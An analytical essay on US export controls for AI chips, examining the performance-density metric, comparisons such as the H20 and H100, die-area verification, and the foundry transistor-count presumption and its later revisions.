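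The limits do well on the simplest test, which is separating old chips from new ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* checked 102 Nvidia data-centre chips against the export rules of 2022 and 2025. No chip from before 2019 fell under either version, and most chips from 2020 onwards did. But the proxy has to stand in for manufacturing quality, the cost of an operation and usefulness for AI, and a chip can be good on one of these and poor on another.

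### Manufacturing and design

Performance density is the number of transistors per square millimetre multiplied by the TPP per transistor. The first depends mostly on the manufacturing process and the second mostly on the design. The table shows both factors for five generations of Nvidia's largest chips. It uses the dense 16-bit rate throughout, so new number formats do not affect the comparison.

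| Chip | Process | TPP at 16 bits | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Transistors per mm² (millions) | TPP per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 339 | 610 | 0.56 | 25 | 22 |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 2,000 | 815 | 2.45 | 26 | 95 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 66 | 92 |
| H100 (2022) | 4N | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 98 | 198 |
| B200 (2024) | 4NP | 36,000 | About 1,600 | 22.5 | 130 | 173 |

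The B200's area is an estimate because Nvidia has not given the exact size of the chip's two dies, which are close to the reticle limit. Together they cannot exceed about 1,716 mm², so the chip's performance density is at least 21.0. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that Nvidia's public documents have become less thorough with its latest chips. The table has no 2026 accelerators because makers now often announce a transistor count without a die area.

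Performance density more than quadrupled from the P100 to the V100, although Nvidia hardly changed its manufacturing process. The V100 was Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices. Each tensor core could do 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. The A100's gain came instead from its 7 nm process, which fitted 2.5 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as the V100 had. Performance density rose by about the same factor. TPP per transistor fell slightly, partly because Nvidia used transistors for a much larger cache.

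Performance density rose from the A100 to the H100 by a factor of 1.5 from the manufacturing process and a further 2.1 from the design. The H100's clock runs about 30 per cent faster, and each of its processing blocks does twice as many multiply-accumulates per cycle. The B200 has more than double the H100's total processing performance, but its performance density is only 16 per cent higher because most of the gain came from using two dies instead of one.

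The answer to how much of the rise came from the process depends on where one starts counting. Density rose about 40-fold from the P100 to the B200, 5.2 times from the process and 7.8 times from the design. Starting from the V100, after tensor cores had arrived, the process accounts for a factor of 5.0 and the design for only 1.8. (Transistor density is itself a rough measure of the process, since cache packs more tightly than other circuits.)

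Older studies attributed performance density almost entirely to the manufacturing process. Yu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Software-Defined Design Space Exploration for an Efficient DNN Accelerator Architecture*, wrote that the density of graphics processors had barely risen since 2011, apart from a gain when manufacturers moved from 28 to 20 nm. Baischer, Wess and TaheriNejad (2021), in *Learning on Hardware*, found that density at 32 bits depended mainly on the size of the features the factory could print. Both descriptions are reasonable for ordinary arithmetic units, but the process explains less of the density of AI chips, because tensor cores also raise it.

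A specialised design can also reach a high performance density on an old process. Groq, a maker of inference chips, rates its first chip at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 6,000. The die measures about 725 mm², so its performance density is 8.3. That is higher than the A100's, although Groq used a 14 nm process and Nvidia used 7 nm. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) describes a 40 nm chip with more performance per unit area than two competitors at 12 and 16 nm. Transistors at 40 nm are planar, so that chip would have no applicable die area under the export rules.

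Low density is also poor evidence of an old manufacturing process. The H20 has the same die as the H100 but less than a sixth of its density, because Nvidia disabled or slowed most of the H20's arithmetic. Density is a fair guide to the process only for chips sold at close to full speed.

### Why a new number format usually leaves density alone

Chips that use shorter numbers can do more operations in the same area. Baischer and colleagues called this a simple way to raise performance density, but they counted operations without regard to length. TPP multiplies the operations by their bit length, which normally cancels the gain. For the A100:

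156 × 32 = 312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The operations double each time the length of the numbers is halved, because the wires and registers that feed the arithmetic units can carry twice as many of them. TPP and the density of 6.04 stay the same.

The B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations, a ratio of about 3.1 instead of the usual 2. The 8-bit rate gives a TPP of 36,000, the same as the B200's, and the 4-bit rate gives 56,000. On about 1,600 mm² of silicon, the higher TPP raises the performance density from 22.5 to 35, with no gain in 16-bit speed. Nvidia also cut the B300's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers rarely need, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* suggests that Nvidia reused those transistors for other formats.

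TPP and performance density don't reflect the speed gained from using shorter numbers, which matters to buyers. A developer who can run a model with 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones gets four times as many operations per second from an A100, often with little loss of accuracy. A chip that supports only 32-bit numbers could have the same TPP and performance density but be far less useful to that developer.

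### Energy and the cost of an operation

CSET's claim about energy holds for the chips in the table. TPP per watt of rated power is 6.7 for the V100, 12.5 for the A100, 22.6 for the H100 and about 36 for the B200, and the chips rank in the same order by density. Within one generation, density and energy efficiency are less closely related. The small L4 gets about 27 per watt, more than the H100, although its density is a third as high. It has slower memory, which uses less power, and a modest power limit that keeps its circuits running at an efficient speed.

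Density is a weaker guide to price. The H200 is an H100 with better memory, so it has the same die and density, 6.7 times the H20's. But *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* calculates that a dollar buys only about twice as much TPP in an H200 as in an H20. Logic silicon is a small share of the price. The rest goes to memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit, none of which shrinks when the logic becomes denser.

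Prices also rise with each generation. In the same data, 16-bit performance grew by 62 per cent a year and performance per dollar by 41 per cent. A denser chip therefore usually makes an operation cheaper, as CSET argued, but by much less than the difference in density.

### Memory bandwidth

The most common criticism of the ratio is that it leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can generate text. The omission grows more serious as chips improve, because more and more work has to wait for memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 16-bit computing power grew about seven-fold from the A100 to the B200, while memory bandwidth grew only four-fold.

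Chips with identical TPP and performance density can still perform differently. The H100 and H200 share a die and differ mainly in memory, with the H200's bandwidth 43 per cent higher. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports tests of both chips under a series of power limits. At 700 watts, the H200 processed 34,107 tokens per second in pre-training, the main stage of training, which was 13 per cent more than the H100's 30,271. In inference it processed 2,418 tokens per second, 10 per cent more than the H100's 2,191. At 200 watts, the H100 was slightly ahead in pre-training.

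A gap of that size would matter little to a regulator. The H20 is a harder case, because Nvidia cut most of the chip's computing power but kept its fast memory.

### The H20 and the H100 compared

How the H20 compares with the H100 depends on how many operations a job does for each byte it reads from memory. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates that the bottleneck shifts from memory to the arithmetic units at about 74 operations per byte on the H20 and about 590 on the H100.

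Below that point, a chip's speed is its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations per byte, and above it, the speed is the chip's peak arithmetic rate. For 8-bit work, Liu lists the H20 at 4.00 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 296 trillion operations per second, and the H100 at 3.35 terabytes and 1,979 trillion operations per second. These figures give the following ideal speeds.

| Operations per byte | H20 (trillions per second) | H100 (trillions per second) | H20 speed relative to H100 |
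|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 44 | 37 | 1.19 |
| 74 | 296 | 248 | 1.19 |
| 88 | 296 | 295 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 296 | 670 | 0.44 |
| 590 or more | 296 | About 1,979 | 0.15 |

Generating text falls near the top of the table. Liu modelled a cluster of 16 H20s running a language model of the DeepSeek-V3.2 type, with 671 billion weights, for 64 users at a time, each with 8,000 tokens of context. Each step does only about 11 operations per byte. Even with the memory running at 80 per cent of its peak, the H20's arithmetic units would be 12 per cent busy, and by the same calculation an H100's would be about 1.5 per cent busy. Most of the arithmetic capacity that Nvidia removed from the H20 would have been idle in this job.

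The result depends on the model. DeepSeek's model uses only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts, for each token, and it uses different experts for different users' tokens. With 64 users, the chips read about 87 per cent of the experts at each step but do little work with each. A conventional model uses every weight for every user, so with 8-bit weights and 64 users it would do about 128 operations per byte, ignoring the memory that holds each user's context. The H20 would then be about 30 per cent slower than the H100.

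IFP's estimate that the H20 is 20 per cent faster at inference is close to the 1.19 in the table. The research firm SemiAnalysis published that estimate in November 2023, before the H20 was on sale, so it must have been a projection from the specifications. Neither the estimate nor Liu's study is based on timing the H20 and H100 on the same job. Liu measured an H20 cluster, which reached 81 per cent of its rated memory bandwidth and 89 per cent of its rated 8-bit arithmetic. *RPU* found that an H100 used 32 per cent of its peak bandwidth when several chips generated text together for a few users. The real gap could therefore be wider or narrower than 19 per cent.

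Reading a prompt and training a model belong at the bottom of the table, because the chip processes many tokens with each weight it fetches. The H20 performs these tasks at 15 per cent of the H100's speed. By IFP's figures, training Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in 2024, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate, 2,700 H20s would take about 250 days to train it, and 2,700 H100s would take about 38.

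This figure is also calculated rather than measured, and it may slightly overstate the gap. An H20 can probably use a larger share of its peak computing power than an H100, because it has much more memory bandwidth per operation. But if the H20 reaches 89 per cent of its peak on large matrix multiplications and the H100 about 80 per cent, the H100 is still six times as fast.

Density therefore ranks the two chips correctly for training but wrongly for much of text generation. That mattered less in 2023, when BIS was mainly worried about training. Since then, as IFP points out, developers have started using inference to produce training data and to generate attempts at problems, then training models on the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the speed of training on these attempts depends partly on how quickly finished answers reach the chips that update the model.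 A chip that generates text quickly is now useful for training as well. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the control parameters.

### Links between chips

The ratio also leaves out how fast chips can exchange data. The H800 has the same die, TPP and density as the H100, but Nvidia slowed its links and cut its 64-bit arithmetic. Of these two changes, only the slower links matter for AI work. According to IFP, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Its engineers reorganised the work to suit the slower links. This suggests that BIS was right to stop relying on link speed alone, though not that links are unimportant.

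The number of requests that Liu's cluster of 16 H20s can handle at once depends heavily on how engineers divide the model among the chips. One method leaves room for about 70 simultaneous requests, because every chip has to store a full copy of each user's context. Another spreads the contexts over the chips and leaves room for about 644, but it sends more messages, and a single user would wait 2.4 times as long for each token. These figures are modelled, but Liu measured the speed of the links. In one common type of exchange, the chips achieved 43 gigabytes per second on connections rated at 100.

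### Area spent on memory

Putting more memory on the die lowers a chip's density but often makes it faster. Groq's chip, which uses only on-die memory, is an extreme case. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Groq's chip has 11% of the H100's computing power per square millimetre, and a SambaNova chip has 40%. But Groq's chip was up to 300 times as fast as an H100 on some small operations.

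The figure of 0.11 appears to compare floating-point rates, using the H100's sparse rate. With the dense rate, it would be about 0.21. TPP is based on the highest-scoring format, which for Groq is 8-bit integers, and this gives a ratio of 0.43 (8.3 ÷ 19.4). The Groq chip's performance density therefore ranges from about a tenth to nearly half of the H100's, depending on the number format and whether the H100's sparse or dense rate is used.

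Groq's advantage shrinks on larger jobs, which need hundreds of its chips because each has only 230 megabytes of memory. When Golden and colleagues analysed a language model with 70 billion weights, Groq was among the best platforms for generating text only when they assumed that communication took no time. SambaNova's chips, by contrast, did well when serving many requests at once. Chips with on-die memory can therefore be fast despite low performance density, but not on every job.

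Density doesn't affect the licence for Groq's chip, because a TPP of 6,000 puts it in 3A090.a anyway. It would matter for a similar chip with a TPP below 4,800, where extra memory could both speed up the chip and move it into a less restricted category.

### Rated peaks and real work

Chips differ in how much of their rated peak they reach, even on one large matrix multiplication, which is about the easiest job there is. *LLMQ* (2025) measured 270 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's L40S, about 75 per cent of its rated 362 trillion. On a similar test, a GeForce RTX 4090 reached about 103 per cent of its rating, and a cheaper gaming card reached 108 per cent.

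Chips run well below their peak speed when training a whole model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), 128 H100s averaged 558 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, or 56 per cent of their peak. Training of the Beam model on B300s reached 21 per cent of peak in steady running, and 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts were included. The steady rate is about 470 trillion operations per second for each B300, which is slower than the H100s in the other project even though the B300 has more than twice the 16-bit peak. The two models have different structures, so this is not a fair test of the hardware, but it does show that the model and the software can outweigh a generation of progress in rated performance.

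TPP can also rank chips from different makers wrongly. AMD's MI300X has a TPP about a third higher than the H100's and much faster memory, but in *AI Application Benchmarking* it processed 16,843 tokens per second in pre-training at 750 watts, 44 per cent fewer than the H100 at 700 watts. Nvidia's more mature software is a likely cause. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80 per cent of the H100's TPP but, according to DeepSeek's researchers, only 60 per cent of its real performance.

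Regulating peak performance still makes sense because an exporter can calculate it before selling the chip, and it stays the same whoever buys the chip. Achieved performance depends on the customer's engineers and can rise after the sale. To limit achieved performance, BIS would have to choose a model, a program and a date, and makers would then tune their chips to do badly on that test.

### How a fixed limit ages

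The top density cutoff, 5.92, is just below the 6.04 of the A100, the best Nvidia could do in 2020. Two years later, the H100 was more than three times as dense as the cutoff, and the B300 is about six times as dense. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* likewise notes that the controls in general held exports to a level of performance that the best chips had passed in 2020.

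As performance density rises, the limits begin to cover smaller chips. At the A100's density, a chip needs 265 mm² of silicon to reach a TPP of 1,600, the level at which the density limits begin. At the H100's density it needs 82 mm², and at the B300's about 46 mm², less than half the size of a typical phone processor. BIS exempted gaming chips to avoid this problem, but the exemption does not cover a modest inference card, even one that is no more useful for training a leading model than its predecessors were.

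Once nearly every new data-centre chip exceeds 5.92 at full speed, the cutoff also stops separating good chips from mediocre ones. It still separates new chips from those of 2017, as originally intended, but few people building a large cluster today would be choosing between them.

The density limit may become outdated more slowly than the TPP limit. From the H100 to the B300, TPP rose by a factor of 3.5 and density by a factor of 1.8, with most of the increase in density coming from the 4-bit format. Nvidia achieved much of its recent performance growth by adding silicon, which raises TPP but not density. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* casts doubt on whether larger packages and shorter number formats can sustain the past rate of improvement for long, so both limits might become outdated more slowly in future.

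### The argument that hardware limits are futile

Some critics think no threshold would help. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that better software lets developers build leading models on chips that the limits allow, and that chipmakers will always design another chip just below any new threshold. Their main example is Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which performed about as well as the best openly available models of its time and, according to the company's documentation, used H20s.

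Gupta and colleagues list the methods in Tencent's published code. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, so only part of it runs for each token. Tencent did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as with 32-bit numbers. It also split the model across many chips that could read one another's memory directly. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory helped, because a chip with more memory can hold a larger share of the model.

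The evidence about the hardware is too thin to support the argument. Gupta and colleagues could tell from the code only that the chips were among Nvidia's recent data-centre models, which include the A100 and the H100. The claim that they were H20s relies on Tencent's own statement, and IFP notes that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adjusting an already trained model. The H20's rated speed in the matrix arithmetic that dominates training is 15 per cent of the H100's, but Gupta and colleagues put its performance at three quarters of the H100's. The limit therefore reduced performance far more than they assumed.

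Another difficulty is that the same software works on better chips. A company with H100s can also use 16-bit numbers and a mixture of experts. If a method halves the computing needed for a given model, both companies benefit, and the one with more computing power can still train a larger model or finish sooner. Such methods make a fixed level of ability easier to reach, which is a serious problem for a government that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach but less of a problem for one that wants to stay ahead.

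*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, defends the controls on the second ground. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a one-off 2.5-fold saving equals less than eight months of growth. McGuire estimated that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would make about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers have also complained of the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

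McGuire's figures are better evidence for controlling total computing power than for 3A090's method of doing so. Huawei's output is low mainly because of separate restrictions on chip-making equipment and on the use of foreign factories. The totals are also sums of TPP, which doesn't measure memory, so a million H20s would look like a small addition to China's capacity even if buyers wanted them mostly for generating text.

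It is also unclear how long such a shortage lasts. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* acknowledges that controls make computing power more expensive for rivals in the short term but expresses doubt that the gap will last. It compares the controls with Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is imperfect because a country that had copied a loom could keep using it for decades, while AI developers need better chips every few years.

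Gupta and colleagues would rather have the government identify the uses of AI that threaten public safety and set regularly updated tests for them. Officials would then train models on restricted hardware to estimate what a foreign developer could achieve. These tests would measure capability directly, which no ratio of chip specifications can do. But exporters could not use them to determine whether they could ship a particular chip, so BIS would still need some limit on hardware. If Tencent did train Hunyuan-Large on H20s, it needed nearly seven to match the rated speed of each H100, and the limits made the model more expensive but did not stop Tencent from training it.

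## Checking a chip's density

Checking a chip's performance density requires its TPP and its die area. Anyone can calculate TPP from the operations per second listed on the chip's datasheet. Die area is harder to find because makers often leave it off the datasheet, although the designer and the factory know it exactly. CSET could not calculate a density for some of the 100 or more chips it analysed in 2023 because it could not find their die areas.

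BIS relies mostly on what companies tell it. A notice must include the chip's TPP and density, along with a datasheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip, according to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. Some exporters, such as server makers, do not know the chip's density because they did not design it. In its December 2023 answers, BIS told these exporters to authorise it to ask the designer, and said it would probably already have the figure in most cases.

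BIS does not publish a list of chips that qualify for the notice procedure. It told companies that its decision also depends on the buyer, the use and the quantity. That is a good reason not to promise approval in advance, but BIS could publish a list of die areas without doing so, and exporters could then check their figures. BIS expects several exporters to file notices for the same chip, so it can at least compare what they declare.

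A bigger weakness is that BIS receives a notice only if the exporter has already concluded that 3A090 covers the chip. An exporter who calculates a density of 3.1 for a chip with a TPP of 1,900 concludes that 3A090 doesn't cover it and files no notice.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China goes further for the chips it covers. The applicant must certify, with supporting data, that the chip is below the rule's performance limits. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chip's performance, according to the rule's summary (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But those limits are on TPP and memory bandwidth, so the laboratory doesn't need to measure the die. A speed test is also better at catching a false claim than at confirming a true one, because a chip that runs well above its rating has been rated too low, while a chip that runs below its rating may just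 have poor software.

### Measuring a die from outside

The most direct way to find a die's area is to buy the product and open it. A technician removes the cooler and any metal lid, dissolves or grinds away packaging material if necessary, and measures the silicon with calipers or a microscope. Calipers accurate to 0.05 mm measure each side of a 25 mm square die to within 0.2 per cent, so the area is accurate to within about 0.4 per cent.

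Many published die areas come from photographs. The analyst works out the die's size by comparing it with something of known size in the picture, such as the package or a memory stack. Measuring each side 1 per cent short makes the area 2 per cent too small. Tilting the camera by 8 degrees can make one side look 1 per cent shorter.

Even a perfect measurement of a die's area may differ from the maker's figure. Factories leave narrow strips between dies for the saw, and part of the strip stays attached to each die. If that makes a 25 mm square die 0.1 mm longer and wider, its area grows by 0.8 per cent. BIS has not said whether exporters should count the leftover strip as part of the die's area.

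An analyst can often look up the die area of a cut-down product instead of measuring it. Nvidia's L20, for example, uses the same die as the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that hobbyists have taken apart many times. This works only if the maker has reused a die and someone has identified it. Chips that a company designs for its own data centres may never go on sale, so outsiders may not be able to examine them.

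The crudest way to estimate a die's area is to divide its transistor count, which makers often advertise, by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. Designs on the same process vary too much in density for this to work well. Nvidia made both the H100 and the L20's die on its 4N process, but the H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre and the L20's die has about 125 million. Dividing the L20's 76.3 billion transistors by the H100's density gives an area of 776 mm², which is 27 per cent too large.

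Packages with several dies are even harder to check. In AMD's MI300X, the compute dies cover most of the base dies, so a photograph from above does not show all the logic. An outsider may also have to cut through a die and look at it under an electron microscope to learn whether its transistors are non-planar, which determines whether its area counts.

### An error that moves the L20

These errors matter only for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, and only near a cutoff. One such chip is the L20, which has a TPP of 1,912 and so stays outside 3A090 only if its die is larger than 597.5 mm² (1,912 ÷ 3.2). The usual figure for its die is 609 mm², 1.9 per cent above that minimum.

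| How the analyst gets the area | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual published figure | 609 | 3.14 | Outside 3A090 |
| Calipers, each side 0.2% short | 607 | 3.15 | Outside 3A090 |
| Photograph, each side 1% short | 597 | 3.20 | .b |
| Transistor count, using the H100's figure | 776 | 2.46 | Outside 3A090 |

Underestimating each side of the L20 by a quarter of a millimetre would make it look like a chip that needs a notice before it can be exported to China. Outsiders can therefore check the L20 with calipers but not reliably from a photograph. The H20 allows a larger error, because an analyst would have to underestimate its area by about 9 per cent before its density reached the threshold of 3.2.

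### What a foundry can see

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, can easily determine a die's area but has difficulty determining its performance. The foundry prints the die, so it knows the dimensions to a fraction of a micrometre.

The H100's 8-bit rate is the product of three numbers:

132 processing blocks × 8,192 operations per clock cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 1,979 trillion operations per second

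After TSMC has made the die, Nvidia decides how many of the die's 144 blocks to leave on and how fast to run them. A wafer leaving the factory could therefore become H100s with a performance density of 19.4 or H20s with a performance density of 2.91.

A dishonest customer can instead use the same uncertainty to understate a chip's performance. Suppose a designer orders a 300 mm² die on a 7 nm process and tells the foundry that its TPP will be 1,500, below the 1,600 floor. If the designer later runs it 20 per cent faster, the TPP rises to 1,800 and the density to 6.0, which puts the chip in 3A090.a. The designer could also leave the speed alone and have another company put four of the dies in one package, for a TPP of 6,000.

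In theory, a foundry could estimate the peak rate from the design file, which describes every layer of the circuit. But CSET reported in 2023 that foundries lacked the technology to screen these files for TPP and density, and relied mainly on what customers told them. TSMC had the same limitations when Chinese companies sent it downgraded designs later that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's file, and that it is hard to work out performance from the file.

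US law still gives foundries a reason to question their customers. A Chinese company that designs a restricted chip with American software needs a licence just to send the design file to a foundry abroad. A foundry that makes the chip may share in the violation if it knew the customer had no licence or probably had none. CSET notes that the law treats what one employee knows as known to the whole firm.

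### The 50-billion-transistor warning sign

In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a "red flag" they could check for, a sign that a customer's product probably needed a licence. The flag applied if the product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The foundry then had to investigate and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. CSET thought at the time that this would make it much harder for Chinese designers to evade the controls.

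The A100, with 54 billion transistors and HBM, meets both conditions, but many chips covered by 3A090 do not. Nvidia's L4, for example, falls under 3A090.a but has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM. A customer could also order dies with 49 billion transistors each and have someone else package two together.

In October 2024, the press reported a case that the warning sign had missed. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, had found a logic die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor. Since 2020, US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei without a licence. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

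The 910B is rated at about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,120, enough to fall under 3A090.a at any density. Common estimates put its die at about 665 mm². If the die had as many transistors per square millimetre as the A100, which TSMC also makes at 7 nm, it would have about 44 billion, too few to trigger the warning. TSMC knew the die's exact area and layout, but it relied on the customer for information about the chip's performance and final buyer.

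### The January 2025 presumption

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical", and that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the limits. Since 31 January 2025, its rules have required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-centre chip covered by 3A090.a. Unless a company can overcome the presumption, it needs a licence for the chip wherever 3A090.a chips require one. The presumption does not apply to anyone else in the supply chain.

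A trusted designer can overcome the presumption by stating the chip's TPP and density. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also accepted "authorised" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, if they had no Chinese parent and agreed to let the foundry report on them. Each quarter the foundry sends BIS the designer's product names and the quantities sold, with a questionnaire about warning signs such as a customer that seems to be overpaying. BIS says designers in these places provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. Most of the industry therefore still declares its own chips' figures, but BIS now decides which designers' declarations are sufficient.

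A designer without this status can still have its chip cleared by transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies does. The packager then certifies that the count is below a limit. BIS chose this measure because a foundry can verify the process node immediately and confirm the transistor count with the packager.

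| Year of export | Limit with HBM (billion) | Limit without HBM (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2029 onwards | 30 | 40 |

(BIS gave no separate figure for 2028. The January text also has a slip in its closing paragraph, which tells foundries to presume that chips *below* the limits are restricted. The preamble makes clear that BIS meant chips above them.)

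To estimate the count, the company multiplies the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors per square millimetre that its process can achieve, and adds up the dies in the package:

Approximate transistor count = (D₁ × A₁) + (D₂ × A₂) + …

A company can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the process (D) by the area of the die (A). The estimate is usually too high, because few designs pack transistors that tightly. Outside estimates put TSMC's 7 nm process at about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, which would give the A100 74 billion transistors instead of its actual 54 billion. BIS accepts the overestimate because a chip that passes with too high a count is certainly below the limit. In close cases, the company can use design software to count the transistors in the design file.

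The formula covers every advanced logic die in the package, so dies that each pass alone can still fail when combined. At 7 nm, one 300 mm² die counts as 27 billion transistors, and a package with two counts as 54 billion.

### How the two measures conflict

A larger die raises a chip's estimated transistor count but lowers its performance density, so the two tests can give different results for the same chip. The 300 mm² die with a TPP of 1,800 is one example. The other version below has the same TPP on a larger die.

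| 7 nm chip with a TPP of 1,800 | Density | Under 3A090 | Estimated transistors | Under the transistor limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm² | 6.0 | .a | 27 billion | Cleared |
| 570 mm² | 3.2 (3.16) | Outside | 51 billion | Presumed to be in .a |

The chip that 3A090 restricts most passes the transistor test, while the one it does not restrict at all fails. The larger chip would still fail if the transistors in its design file were counted, because even at the A100's actual density of 66 million transistors per square millimetre, it would have about 38 billion. A designer without trusted status who adds die area to comply with the density limits therefore becomes subject to the presumption.

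Clearing the smaller chip does not change its legal classification. It is still in .a, so an exporter further down the chain would still need a licence where one applies. But the foundry may ship the chip without a licence if it has no other reason for suspicion.

BIS called it "very unlikely" that a chip under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. This is probably true of most chips that small designers order, since phone and network processors use much of their silicon for other things. The claim is less convincing for a chip designed only for AI. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a slice of it with 29 billion would have a TPP of about 5,700, above even the 4,800 TPP limit.

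### What the industry asked for

In its March 2025 comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association mainly requested an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. By the same proportion, a slice of an H100 with just under 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a density of 19.4, which puts it in .a. An exemption at 8 billion would fit the existing rules better, since the TPP of a slice with just under 8 billion transistors would fall just below the 1,600 floor. The association also offered a narrower exemption that would exclude chips with HBM or fast connections to other dies, the chips most useful for building a larger processor.

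The association also wanted BIS to exempt wafers on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. These produce a few hundred dies of each design. If BIS insisted on a limit, the association suggested 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. That is too few for a large cluster, but the proposal doesn't limit how many runs a customer may book. The case is stronger for exempting the test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, because those chips go back to the foundry after packaging.

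Another complaint was that a foundry needs the packager's certificate before it ships the dies, when the packager has not yet received them and can only certify a plan. The association asked BIS to drop the requirement when the foundry ships to an approved packager. This is a flaw in the procedure, but a certificate issued after the packager receives the dies would come too late to stop the shipment.

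The association also asked BIS to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do nothing except keep the surface of the die uniform during manufacturing. Leaving them out would help a company that counts from the design file. It would make no difference to the estimate from area, which ignores what the designer drew. (The silicon under dummy transistors does count as die area, so they slightly lower a chip's density.)

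### Changes since 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the wording of entry 3A090 in February 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme it had issued in the same week as the foundry rule. But the foundry rule was still in effect in mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier confirmed at the time.

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer that wanted to keep it after 13 April 2026 had to apply for full approval, and the status would lapse 180 days after the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

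A larger change came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a licence. A transistor count from the foundry or the packager will no longer clear these designers' chips, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. The change applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country already on the control list, or in one of the five countries that the same rule added, such as Singapore. 이 describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that keep each chip below the transistor limit and order from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

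The only route left to these designers is a statement of TPP and density from an approved or authorised company. Companies with Chinese headquarters or parents cannot obtain either status, so a foundry would apparently need a licence to ship them any chip made at 16/14 nm or below, however slow it is. Morrison Foerster say the routes affected depend on where the designer or its parent is based. The firm's list of the rule's changes includes none of the exemptions the industry requested in 2025. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

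## Limits used beside or instead of density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has apparently not changed the density cutoffs since October 2023, but most of the limits it has added since then are based on other measures. Three are based on memory, which is not part of performance density, and another is based on the computing power that a data centre rents out. Companies can try to get around these limits in the same two ways as the older limits, by splitting a chip into smaller chips or by adding silicon that does little computing.

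### Memory bandwidth density

BIS can use the chip limits to keep finished processors out of China, but not to stop a Chinese factory from making them. The factory's customer still needs high-bandwidth memory for the processors, and in 2024 nearly all of it came from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. That December, BIS (2024) added this memory to the control list as paragraph 3A090.c. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the paragraph also covers memory made outside the United States, under a rule for foreign products made with American technology.

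The paragraph uses a ratio of its own:

Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in mm²

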